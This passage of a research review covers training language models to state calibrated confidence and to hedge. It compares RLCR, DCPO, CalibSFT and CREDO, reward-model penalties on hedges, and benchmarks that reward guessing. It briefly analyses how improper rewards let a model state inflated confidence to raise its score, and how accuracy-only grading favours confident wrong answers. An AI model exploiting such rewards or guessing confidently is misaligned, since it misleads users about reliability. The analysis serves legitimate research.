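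| RLVR with a classifier (Brier loss) | 63.0% | 0.09 | 0.65 | 53.9% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After RLVR, the model's stated confidence was almost always above 0.9 and did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The classifiers are separate models, like Kapoor and colleagues' estimators, and were trained on the RLVR model's answers. RLCR matched or beat them on every measure except accuracy on HotpotQA, where it was about a point lower, and it needed only one model.

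On HotpotQA, though, the probability that the RLVR model assigned to its own answer separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21. A constant confidence of 0.62 would have scored about 0.24, so most of the improvement over RLVR came from getting the average confidence right.

MIT EECS reports that RLCR reduced calibration error by up to 90%. It did so on HotpotQA, but on the six other datasets error fell by roughly half, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining error is often high. On unfamiliar datasets, when they sampled several answers to a question with only one right answer, the model's confidences often added up to more than 1. Averages can hide such problems. On the common-sense questions, where every method got about 90% right, the RLVR model looked well calibrated only because its stated confidence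 was always between 85% and 100%.

In a second experiment, on maths, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 at nearly the same accuracy. The classifiers also reached an ECE of 0.10 and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR caught up with the classifiers after brief supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples that included another model's critiques of the answers. That version's accuracy on other subjects dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%, mostly because it often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

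Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than from writing about uncertainty. When the researchers asked the RLVR model to analyse its doubts before stating a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA only fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when they told it to skip the analysis. They also trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Its ECE was 0.31, probably because this reward, like Park and colleagues' points, only distinguishes between chances of being right above and below one half.

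### Whether calibration costs accuracy

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that training for accuracy and training for calibration move an overconfident model's weights in opposite directions. They assume that the model's correct responses to a question tend to have higher confidence than its incorrect ones. Training for accuracy makes the correct responses more likely, which raises average confidence. Training for calibration has to lower average confidence, which makes the correct responses less likely.

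Their proof treats the model's current accuracy as a fixed target when calculating the direction of the calibration update. It also describes a single training step, whereas Damani and colleagues' theorem describes the best end point. Both results can be true because a reward can have the right optimum and still be hard to optimize.

Ma and colleagues' solution, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), rewards two parts of the response separately. It rewards the reasoning and answer only for correctness. It rewards the confidence for being close to a target that combines whether that response was correct with the share of correct answers among all the responses sampled for the question. On five maths benchmarks, DCPO got 60.8% right with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. Without the separation, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258.

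The evidence that RLCR lowers accuracy is weaker than it looks. One of the main examples is the 2024 AIME, a maths contest, where accuracy was 40.0% after RLVR and 32.8% after RLCR. The contest has only 30 problems, so the gap is about two problems. Some of the drop also seems to come simply from asking the model to state its confidence, since the RLVR model averaged 60.4% on the five benchmarks without being asked and 57.4% when asked.

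DCPO's confidence reward is also flawed because it uses the absolute distance from the target, which Tan and colleagues note is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time and can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones. With equal weights, the target is 0.8 for right responses and 0.3 for wrong ones, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 0.8 rather than its actual accuracy of 0.6.

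Two other research groups provide a useful check because both trained Qwen3-8B on the same collection of maths problems: Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, and Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*. The groups used different mixes of maths tests, so the useful comparison is between RLVR and RLCR within a row.

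| Research group | Accuracy, RLVR → RLCR | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 57.4% → 56.5% | 0.372 → 0.139 | 0.53 → 0.75 |
| Wang and colleagues | 64.2% → 65.3% | 0.315 → 0.145 | 0.73 → 0.82 |
| Fan and colleagues | 70.6% → 68.2% | 0.199 → 0.159 | 0.78 → 0.83 |

Calibration and discrimination improved every time. Accuracy changed by between −2.4 and +1.1 points, so a small loss is plausible, but a large one is not. Fan and colleagues also trained a model with DCPO, which had the best accuracy of the three methods (72.2%) but an ECE of 0.217, worse than RLCR's and slightly worse than plain RLVR's.

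### Models start with only a few confidence values

Wang and colleagues found a different obstacle in how models state confidence before this training begins. They sampled ten responses per question from three open models, including Qwen3-8B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers had nearly the same high confidence as right ones.

Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model actually writes. If a model almost never says 0.3, it rarely gets the chance to find out that 0.3 would have scored well. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for a model that chooses among a fixed list of confidence values. The training signal for each value is

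(probability of stating the value) × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

so a value that the model rarely states barely moves, however good it is.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model gives its confidence as either 0.95 or 0.3. If it gives 0.3 in half of its samples, the training signal towards 0.3 is about 0.106. If it gives 0.3 in only 1% of them, the signal is about 0.004, which is 25 times smaller. At that 1% rate, a set of eight samples per question would contain no 0.3 about 92% of the time.

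When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise, and it continued to use only a few different confidence values. They conclude that the model mostly changed how often it gave each value until its average confidence matched its accuracy. The trained model's confidence also fell too little on harder problems. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

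RLCR did improve discrimination somewhat. Across the eight maths benchmarks, AUROC was 0.72 for the untrained model and 0.82 after RLCR, although the training curves don't show this improvement. The results support only the narrower claim that RLCR leaves unused a good deal of the model's ability to distinguish correct from incorrect answers.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a confidence label halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If the model gets 30 of the 50 right, the correct responses get the label 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. Because 61% of these labels are exactly 0 or 1, they select equal numbers of examples for each label. The model learns to state its confidence from all the selected examples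 but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

Starting RLCR from CalibSFT lowered its ECE on maths from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. On eight sets of general questions, ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.18 and AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.71. Accuracy rose by almost two points on both. The same starting point also improved ECE and AUROC for four other calibration methods, including DCPO. CalibSFT was not enough on its own, because on the general questions it cut the untrained model's ECE from 0.47 to 0.25 but also lowered its AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. The supervised examples got the model to use the whole range of confidence, and reinforcement learning then made it better at choosing how much confidence to express in each answer.

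The stage also helped when the model expressed its confidence as "low", "medium" or "high" instead of a number, raising AUROC on maths from 0.74 to 0.80. That is still below the 0.86 for confidence stated to two decimal places. Some of the gap is probably unavoidable, because with only three labels, many right and wrong answers get the same one.

### Reading confidence instead of sampling it

Fan and colleagues blame having the model write its confidence as text. They found that the stated confidences had fewer than ten effective levels, both in the untrained model and after RLVR, RLCR or DCPO. On maths, the models trained with these methods had between 15 and 22 usable cut-offs for deciding which answers to trust. On code, half of the DCPO model's answers had its highest confidence value.

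Writing a number also adds noise, because the model samples the number from its output probabilities. If it writes 0.5 half the time and 0.9 half the time in the same situation, its expected Brier score is 0.04 worse than if it always wrote 0.7. It can avoid this penalty by always writing the same number in a given situation, but then it is limited to the few numbers it tends to use.

To test how much information the written number loses, Fan and colleagues replaced the digit the model wrote with the average of all possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. This requires no retraining.

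| Model, tested on maths | AUROC of the written number | AUROC of the weighted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| RLVR | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| RLCR | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| DCPO | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The RLVR model was never rewarded for calibration, yet its weighted digits separated right answers from wrong ones better than the RLCR model's written numbers did. Much of the ability to rank answers that RLCR seems to teach was therefore already present in the RLVR model, but its written numbers didn't show it. Weighting the digits barely improved the RLVR model's calibration. Its ECE fell only from 0.199 to 0.192 because the digits were still too high on average.

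CREDO (short for "confidence readout") replaces the written confidence number with two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. The confidence is the probability of the "high" token divided by the combined probability of the two. Because this value is continuous, training can adjust it directly, like the output of an ordinary classifier, without waiting for the model to sample a good number. CREDO also gives more weight in training to answers whose outcome differs most from the model's confidence, which raised accuracy.

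In one training run on maths, CREDO reached an accuracy of 75.3%, an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 68.2%, 0.167 and 0.84 for RLCR. CREDO also provided 372 usable cut-offs. Its ECE was still lower when models were trained on code and tested on maths, at 0.117 compared with 0.170 for RLCR.

Two variations suggest that most of the improvement in confidence estimates came from training directly on right and wrong answers, and a smaller amount from making that training part of reinforcement learning. When the researchers kept the two tokens but trained them only through a reward, ECE was 0.262, so a finer scale alone did not help. When they instead added a separate output to an RLVR model and trained it to predict which answers were right, ECE was 0.106 and AUROC was 0.90. This output resembles Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) from 2022, but it judges an answer and not just a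 question.

The drawback is that the text no longer expresses the model's confidence. Software can use the number to trigger a lookup or pass the question to a person, but a reader won't see it unless a developer converts it into words or displays it beside the answer.

### Changes inside the model

If the signal exists before training, the training should need to change very little else. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests this by comparing a model's internal state before and after training. The reward is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. This is the RLCR reward multiplied out. On questions that require factual reasoning, training reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors that were strongly overconfident, with a stated confidence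 above 0.7, fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

They looked at three kinds of evidence:

- They compared the model's output probabilities before and after training at every token. The changes were concentrated on the confidence digit, and the reasoning hardly changed.
- They measured how similar the internal representations were in each layer, on a scale where 1.0 means the same geometry. The similarity stayed close to 1.0 from the first layer to the last.
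- They translated the internal state at the confidence digit into the digits it favoured. Before training, right and wrong answers both ended up at high digits. After training, the late layers sent many of the wrong answers to low ones.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the training sharpens a confidence signal that the pretrained model already has. The evidence fits this but is indirect. A stable internal geometry shows that the training built little that was new, but not that the old features represented the model's own reliability. Features for topic or difficulty could also be connected to the confidence digit. The weighted digits in Fan and colleagues' experiment are better evidence that something useful was there beforehand, because they predict correctness in models that had no calibration training, but they don't show what it was either.

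Supervised fine-tuning did less well than reinforcement learning in Guo and colleagues' comparison. Two versions trained on confidence labels had expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.204 and 0.226 and answered fewer questions correctly than the untrained model. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence gave ECEs of 0.166 to 0.185, but more than half of its wrong answers still had a confidence above 0.5. Reinforcement learning gave an ECE of 0.036, and only 3.2% of wrong answers had a confidence above 0.5.

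They also trained a model to write an uncertainty marker in the middle of its reasoning, which is closer to ordinary hedging than a score at the end. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. The share of wrong answers that included the marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, but much of that gain may be due to better formatting, since the share of properly formatted answers rose from 59% to nearly 100%. In this experiment the late layers did change substantially, so learning to flag doubt during reasoning seems to require more than bringing out a signal the model already has.

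### Limits of the method and limits of the model

A limit comes from the method if changing the training or the readout removes it while the model stays the same. The bunching of confidence values meets this test, because both CalibSFT and CREDO reduced it in Qwen3-8B. So does deliberate failure under the logarithmic score, which disappears when the score has less weight. Results across model sizes also suggest that the method is responsible, since greater ability did not by itself improve stated confidence. Fan and colleagues used RLCR to train versions of Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights. The two larger models were more accurate on maths than the smallest (66% and 68%, against 49%), but their confidence was less well calibrated (ECE of 0.186 and 0.167, against 0.145).

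The HotpotQA results look more like a limit of the model. Damani and colleagues tried written confidence, answer probability, a small probe of the model's internal state and a full-sized classifier, and none had an AUROC above 0.72. If a classifier with 7 billion weights of its own and a large supply of graded answers couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones, a better reward for written confidence probably couldn't either. But some of the shortfall may come from the grading. HotpotQA answers had to match the reference exactly, so a right answer in different words counted as wrong. No confidence estimate can be expected to predict that reliably.

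The cause of the high calibration error on new subjects is less clear. CalibSFT reduced the error considerably, which suggests a problem with the method, but an ECE of 0.18 remained. More varied training questions might lower it further, or the model may have no reliable signal on those subjects.

All of these rewards also require an answer that a program can mark right or wrong. A long answer that mixes true and false claims has no single z to put into the formula.

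## The view that graders train hedging away

Developers rely on RLHF for answers that no program can check. If people and reward models give hedged answers lower ratings, training will remove hedges even from a model that would have used them well. Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" can have a similar effect, because developers compare and select models by their scores.

### How a small penalty removes hedges

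RLHF usually limits how far a model can drift from the one that entered training. The algorithm maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the model's output probabilities have changed. If training fully succeeds, the result is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where x is the question, y is a response, r is the reward for that response, and π_ref and π are the response's probabilities before and after training. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities must still add up to 1. A smaller β lets the reward change the probabilities more.

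Suppose a model can word the same answer with or without a hedge, and the reward model scores the hedged version 0.2 lower. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of hedging by exp(−0.2/0.1), or 0.135. If the model used to hedge on a hard question 80% of the time, the odds fall from 4 to about 0.54, so it now hedges about 35% of the time.

| Reward for adding a hedge | Hedging rate on a hard question | Hedging rate on an easy question |
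|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 80% | 20% |
| −0.2 | 35% | 3% |
| +0.2 | 97% | 65% |

After the penalty, the model still hedges more on the hard question than on the easy one, so someone who sampled many responses could tell the two apart. But a user sees only one response. If the model always gives its most likely wording, it hedged on the hard question before training and hedges on neither question afterwards. If it samples its wording, a hedge is now a stronger warning, because it is about 11 times as likely on the hard question as on the easy one, up from 4 times. An unhedged answer is less reassuring, because it is now only 1.5 times as likely on the easy question as on the hard one, down from 4 times.

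A bonus for hedging works the same way. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 to the score of hedged answers to medical questions. The hedging rate on easy medical questions then rises from 20% to 65%, regardless of whether the model can answer them correctly, and a hedge mostly indicates that the question was medical. This is a prediction from the formula, and it could be tested by comparing hedging with accuracy separately for each subject.

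### Raters and reward models

The penalty in this example is made up, but there is evidence of real ones. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four public datasets that developers had used to train a reward model. The datasets pair a chosen text with a rejected one. Hedging words appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, hedged text won 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text with expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain". Plain text also slightly beat text with expressions of certainty, so the raters disliked hedging but didn't particularly favor expressions of certainty.

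These differences are small, and they don't show that hedging caused the rejections. Writers tend to hedge when they know less, so the hedged answers may also have been worse.

The reward model trained on these datasets had a much clearer bias. When Zhou and colleagues gave it responses to questions about capital cities, its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for hedges.

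Removing a hedge also makes an answer sound confident. In another of their experiments, 25 people saw only the opening words of answers to hard questions about capitals and decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that opened with phrases like "I'm certain", and looked up about 90% of the hedged ones.

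One version had 50 rounds, with feedback after each. After five confidently worded wrong answers early on, participants made the right choice only 86% of the time in the later rounds, even though the wording then perfectly indicated which answers were right. After five needlessly hedged right answers, they made the right choice 98% of the time. Raters who prefer unhedged text may therefore be training models to make the kind of mistake that harms users more.

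Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, kept the answer the same to rule out differences in quality. They took responses that people had chosen or rejected, added a line stating either low confidence (0 to 3) or high confidence (7 to 10), and had reward models score both versions. The high-confidence version consistently scored better, even when people had rejected the response.

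To see how this affects the language model, they had four publicly available models state their confidence on common-sense questions. Two were from before RLHF or a similar method, and two were from after it. The earlier models used a wide range of numbers, while the later ones mostly used the top of the scale. In their own training runs, standard RLHF generally raised accuracy but also raised ECE and lowered AUROC. The formula alone would preserve the ranking of questions, so AUROC probably fell because a model that states 9 or 10 almost every time gives many right and wrong answers the same score.

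### Correcting the reward

Leng and colleagues tested two corrections, neither of which needs an answer key. The first, PPO-M, gives the reward model extra training on responses with random confidence scores. It learns to score high confidence above low confidence on chosen responses, and the reverse on rejected ones. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward to

r = r₀ + 2(r₀ − m)(s − 0.5)

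where r₀ is the reward for the response without its confidence statement, m is a running average of such rewards, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1. A response that scores 2 earns 2.8 if it states 0.9 and 1.2 if it states 0.1. A response that scores 0 earns −0.8 if it states 0.9 and 0.8 if it states 0.1.

Both corrections gave lower ECE and higher AUROC than standard RLHF on two models and six question sets, with similar or better accuracy. On school maths problems, PPO-M lowered the ECE of Llama3-8B by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points.

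These methods need no answer key, so they could also work on open-ended answers, which RLCR can't score. But PPO-C's reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so the best strategy is to state 1 when expecting an above-average reward and 0 when expecting a below-average one. The reward is therefore not a proper scoring rule and gives the model no reason to state 0.7. Both methods also treat the reward model's or the raters' preferences as the truth, so a persuasive wrong answer gets a higher reward if it sounds certain.

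Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that newer reward models still penalize hedges. They tested five, including the leader on RewardBench2, a public benchmark for reward models. They argue that a good reward model should rank unhedged right answers first, then hedged right answers, then hedged wrong answers, then unhedged wrong answers. All five tended to score an unhedged wrong answer above the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of it. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

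Their correction changes the reward model's internal state, the list of numbers it computes before producing a score. They averaged these numbers over hedged answers and over plain versions of the same answers, and treated the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. They then removed the component along that direction from the model's internal state before it scored each answer. The correction needs no retraining, and average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%.

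The correction reduced the penalty on hedges. Afterward, a reward model still scored the plain wording higher when it could already pick out the right answer, but it scored the hedged wording higher when it got the answer wrong. This suggests that the reward models contained some information about which answers were doubtful, and that a general bias against hedges had been masking it.

The correction can also remove useful information. In a second test, the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured the correlation between the label the reward model preferred and whether the answer was right (0 means no relationship). Full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one reward model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, which did best with half the correction. The researchers didn't train a language model with the corrected hedging reward,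 so it isn't known whether a chatbot trained this way would hedge in the right places.

### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' answers, and these judges can penalize hedges too. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five judges on 2,000 answers to factual questions. Each judge graded a plain and a hedged version of each answer, given the question and a reference answer. The table shows how often each judge accepted GPT-4 answers that people had marked correct.

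| Judge | Plain version accepted | Hedged version accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

Larger models were generally less affected, but GPT-4o lost 19 points while GPT-4-turbo gained two. Some hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", were strong enough that a judge might reasonably mistake the response for a refusal.

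The effect can reverse a comparison between two models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added hedges only to GPT-4o's answers, its win rate fell to 22.8%.

People did much better at the factual grading task. Nine annotators graded 100 answers in different versions, and their accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. The task may explain why they didn't show the bias that Zhou and colleagues found in human ratings. The annotators had a reference answer and only had to check for a match. Raters who produce training data for RLHF often have no reference and say which response they prefer, so tone can influence them more. If so, giving raters the facts would help more than telling them to ignore tone.

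### Which stage of training does the damage

Not every study has found that RLHF harms calibration. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the calibration of LLaMA-7B at each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning on instructions made calibration worse, especially when it ran longer. A dataset generated by an OpenAI model did more harm than a more varied one written by volunteers. The RLHF that followed caused no significant further damage.

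This result may not generalize. The researchers ran RLHF with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Their experiments showed that LoRA protects calibration during supervised fine-tuning, so it may have hidden the effect of RLHF. The preference data came from GPT-4's rankings instead of people's. The researchers also measured output probabilities, which can change differently from a model's wording.

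The evidence suggests that RLHF makes models hedge less in their wording. Zhou and colleagues compared three GPT-3 models from successive stages of training. The base model and the supervised model used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the RLHF model used more expressions of certainty than hedges. Leng and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF and found a similar change in the numerical confidence they stated.

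The best recent evidence on output probabilities is *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), which compares the training stages of four openly documented models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Moon measured overconfidence on 500 multiple-choice questions as the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy. Overconfidence was 9.3 percentage points higher after training on preferred and rejected responses than after supervised fine-tuning alone. So preference training can add to overconfidence, although Moon compared existing models and did not run a controlled experiment.

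In OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, calibration got worse after RLHF. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the report as a rare case of a developer documenting how RLHF affects calibration. They checked the reports for nine more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none included a calibration figure.

The damage to probabilities may be fairly easy to undo. Moon notes that the RLHF models in Kadavath and colleagues' 2022 study looked miscalibrated only until the researchers adjusted the temperature, a single number that makes all output probabilities more or less extreme. This is consistent with a signal that survives training in distorted form, but the adjustment doesn't help someone who sees only the text.

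### Why guessing wins on benchmarks

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that a widely used chatbot, when asked for the title of the researcher Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) offers two explanations for such errors. One concerns pretraining, and the other is that most benchmarks reward guessing.

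The second argument is that benchmarks have the same problem as RLVR's right-or-wrong reward. A wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", so guessing gives a model a better expected score, however unsure it is. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score chat responses out of 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" would probably get a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair response with made-up facts could get a 5 or 6.

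Accuracy alone can be misleading, as two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA show. The last column is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

Accuracy ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, even though more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower without that instruction because it abstained, not because it was less able to answer correctly.

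This argument shows what a model should do to get the highest score, but it doesn't show that benchmarks caused today's overconfidence. Benchmarks mostly affect which models and methods developers keep. The clearest evidence of a direct effect comes from Damani and colleagues, who found almost uniformly high stated confidence after RLVR.

The argument also applies more to abstaining than to hedging. On SimpleQA, adding "I think" to an answer doesn't change its grade, so this kind of grading gives developers no reason to preserve hedges that training with raters and reward models is removing.

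### A penalty that sets the threshold

The usual remedy is to penalize wrong answers. A benchmark can set a confidence threshold t by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so it should abstain. If it has an 80% chance, answering scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so it should answer. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

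Giving 0.75 points for abstaining and nothing for an error creates the same incentive, and Kalai and colleagues consider this version easier to understand. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a third version, which gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so an answer with probability p of being right earns p − t on average. If a model states confidence q and answers only when q is above t, averaging this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives exactly half the RLCR reward, so RLCR in effect tests every threshold at once.

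Choosing t is difficult because no single penalty suits every question. A made-up weight limit for a lift does more harm than a made-up meaning for an acronym. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do in exams.

They tested whether an open rubric would reward developers for adding a simple safeguard, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four leading models of the time. With the safeguard, the model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. In the table, the first number in each cell is the result without the safeguard and the second is the result with it.

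| Model | Accuracy, scoring rule not stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Score, stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's score on ordinary accuracy but raised it when the scoring rule was stated. The middle column tests a different safeguard, though. Wrong answers carry no penalty there, so abstaining makes no sense, and the model instead picked the better of its two answers. An error penalty also favoured the safeguard when the models weren't told about it. With an unstated penalty of 1, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the scoring rule gives cautious models a fair chance on plain accuracy. Claude Opus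 4.5 went from 0.37 to 0.46 just from being told to guess.

The models were also quite overconfident in the test. They abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

An open rubric is only useful if models act on the threshold it states. Moon tested this on 12 versions of the four small open models above, using 1,000 trivia-style questions. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

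Moon also varied the wording of the prompt on half of the questions. Adding "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points with that line and by 5.5 points without it, when it should have increased abstention. For one version, up to 40% of the questions got decisions that no fixed belief about the answer could justify, such as declining to answer at a low threshold and then answering at a higher one.

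The models might not have known how likely they were to be right. To check, Moon showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked it to apply the rule. The models' responses to the threshold averaged 0.037, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. So these models failed even when they only had to compare two numbers in the prompt. Models may abstain often on such a test only because the prompt mentions abstaining.

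Prompt wording matters for larger models too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to abstain when their confidence was below a threshold. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and 13 produced abstention rates above 80% at a threshold of 100%.

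Training has only partly fixed the problem. Moon trained one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, on examples with different thresholds. When the examples covered two thresholds, the model didn't consistently follow new ones. When they covered four, it answered less often as the threshold rose, but its decisions still often didn't match the rule it had learned from. In earlier research that Moon reviews, a single model given the penalty responded only weakly to it, while separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better.

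Another option is to have software, rather than the model, decide whether to answer. Moon estimated the chance that each answer was right from P(True), adjusted the estimate using graded examples, and had software compare it with the threshold. Raising the threshold can then never lead to more answers. This method clearly beat the "I abstain" prompt at a threshold of 0.5, but its advantage was uncertain at 0.75 and small at 0.9. The software applies the threshold perfectly but can't improve the estimate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* makes the same point about threshold scoring, which gives a model a reason to use its chance of being right but doesn't ensure that it can estimate that chance accurately.

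Kalai and colleagues raise two objections to their own proposal. The first is that real users rarely state a threshold, so a model that does well on rubrics that state one may still misjudge how much an error would matter to someone asking about a rash or a tax form. Testing for this would require unstated penalties suited to each situation, and people may disagree about what those should be. The second is that the categories of right, wrong and abstain leave out hedged answers like "I would guess", which are often the most useful ones.

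Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose a smaller change: reporting a calibration score next to accuracy on every benchmark. The score would cover stated confidence, so a model could get credit for an uncertain answer instead of having to withhold it. The prominent benchmark Humanity's Last Exam already reports calibration error. Kalai and colleagues note that this error was above 70% for most models, but accuracy is still the main score.

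Developers' written guidance doesn't specify how confident a model should be before it answers, either. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary, the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any confidence threshold between 0 and 1 fits that ranking, so a model that answers whenever it is 5% sure and one that waits until it is 95% sure could both be following it.

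## The view that hedging is limited by what the model can tell apart

A benchmark that penalizes wrong answers gives a model a reason to abstain or hedge, but the model still has to identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Yona and colleagues doubt that models can do this well enough. They focus on models answering short factual questions with clear answers, especially about rare people, works and places, without a search tool. In their view, models have become more accurate on such questions mostly by learning more facts, and have improved much less at recognizing what they don't know. They conjecture that a model may lack the information needed to separate all its true answers from its false ones.

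### A floor under the Brier score

The Brier score makes this limit exact. Let h be the model's internal state when it reports its confidence, and let p_h be the probability that its answer is right, given that state. If the model reports confidence c, its expected Brier score is

E[(c − p_h)²] + E[p_h(1 − p_h)]

where E means the average over questions. Honest reporting removes only the first term, so no report based on h can have an expected score below the average of p_h(1 − p_h).

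In the example with 100 questions, half of Model B's answers had a 90% chance of being right and half had a 30% chance, so its floor is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.15, which is the score it got. Model A gave every answer a confidence of 0.6 and scored 0.24. If A's internal state separates the questions as B's does, training A to report that difference could lower its score to 0.15. If A's state is the same for all 100 questions, no training in how to phrase its confidence will lower its score below 0.24.

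AUROC has a similar limit, because no report can rank answers better than p_h does. Training can make the words follow the state more closely, which is probably most of what a method like CalibSFT does. The model can express a distinction that its state lacks only if the state changes, for example when the model is taught more facts or allowed to reason for longer.

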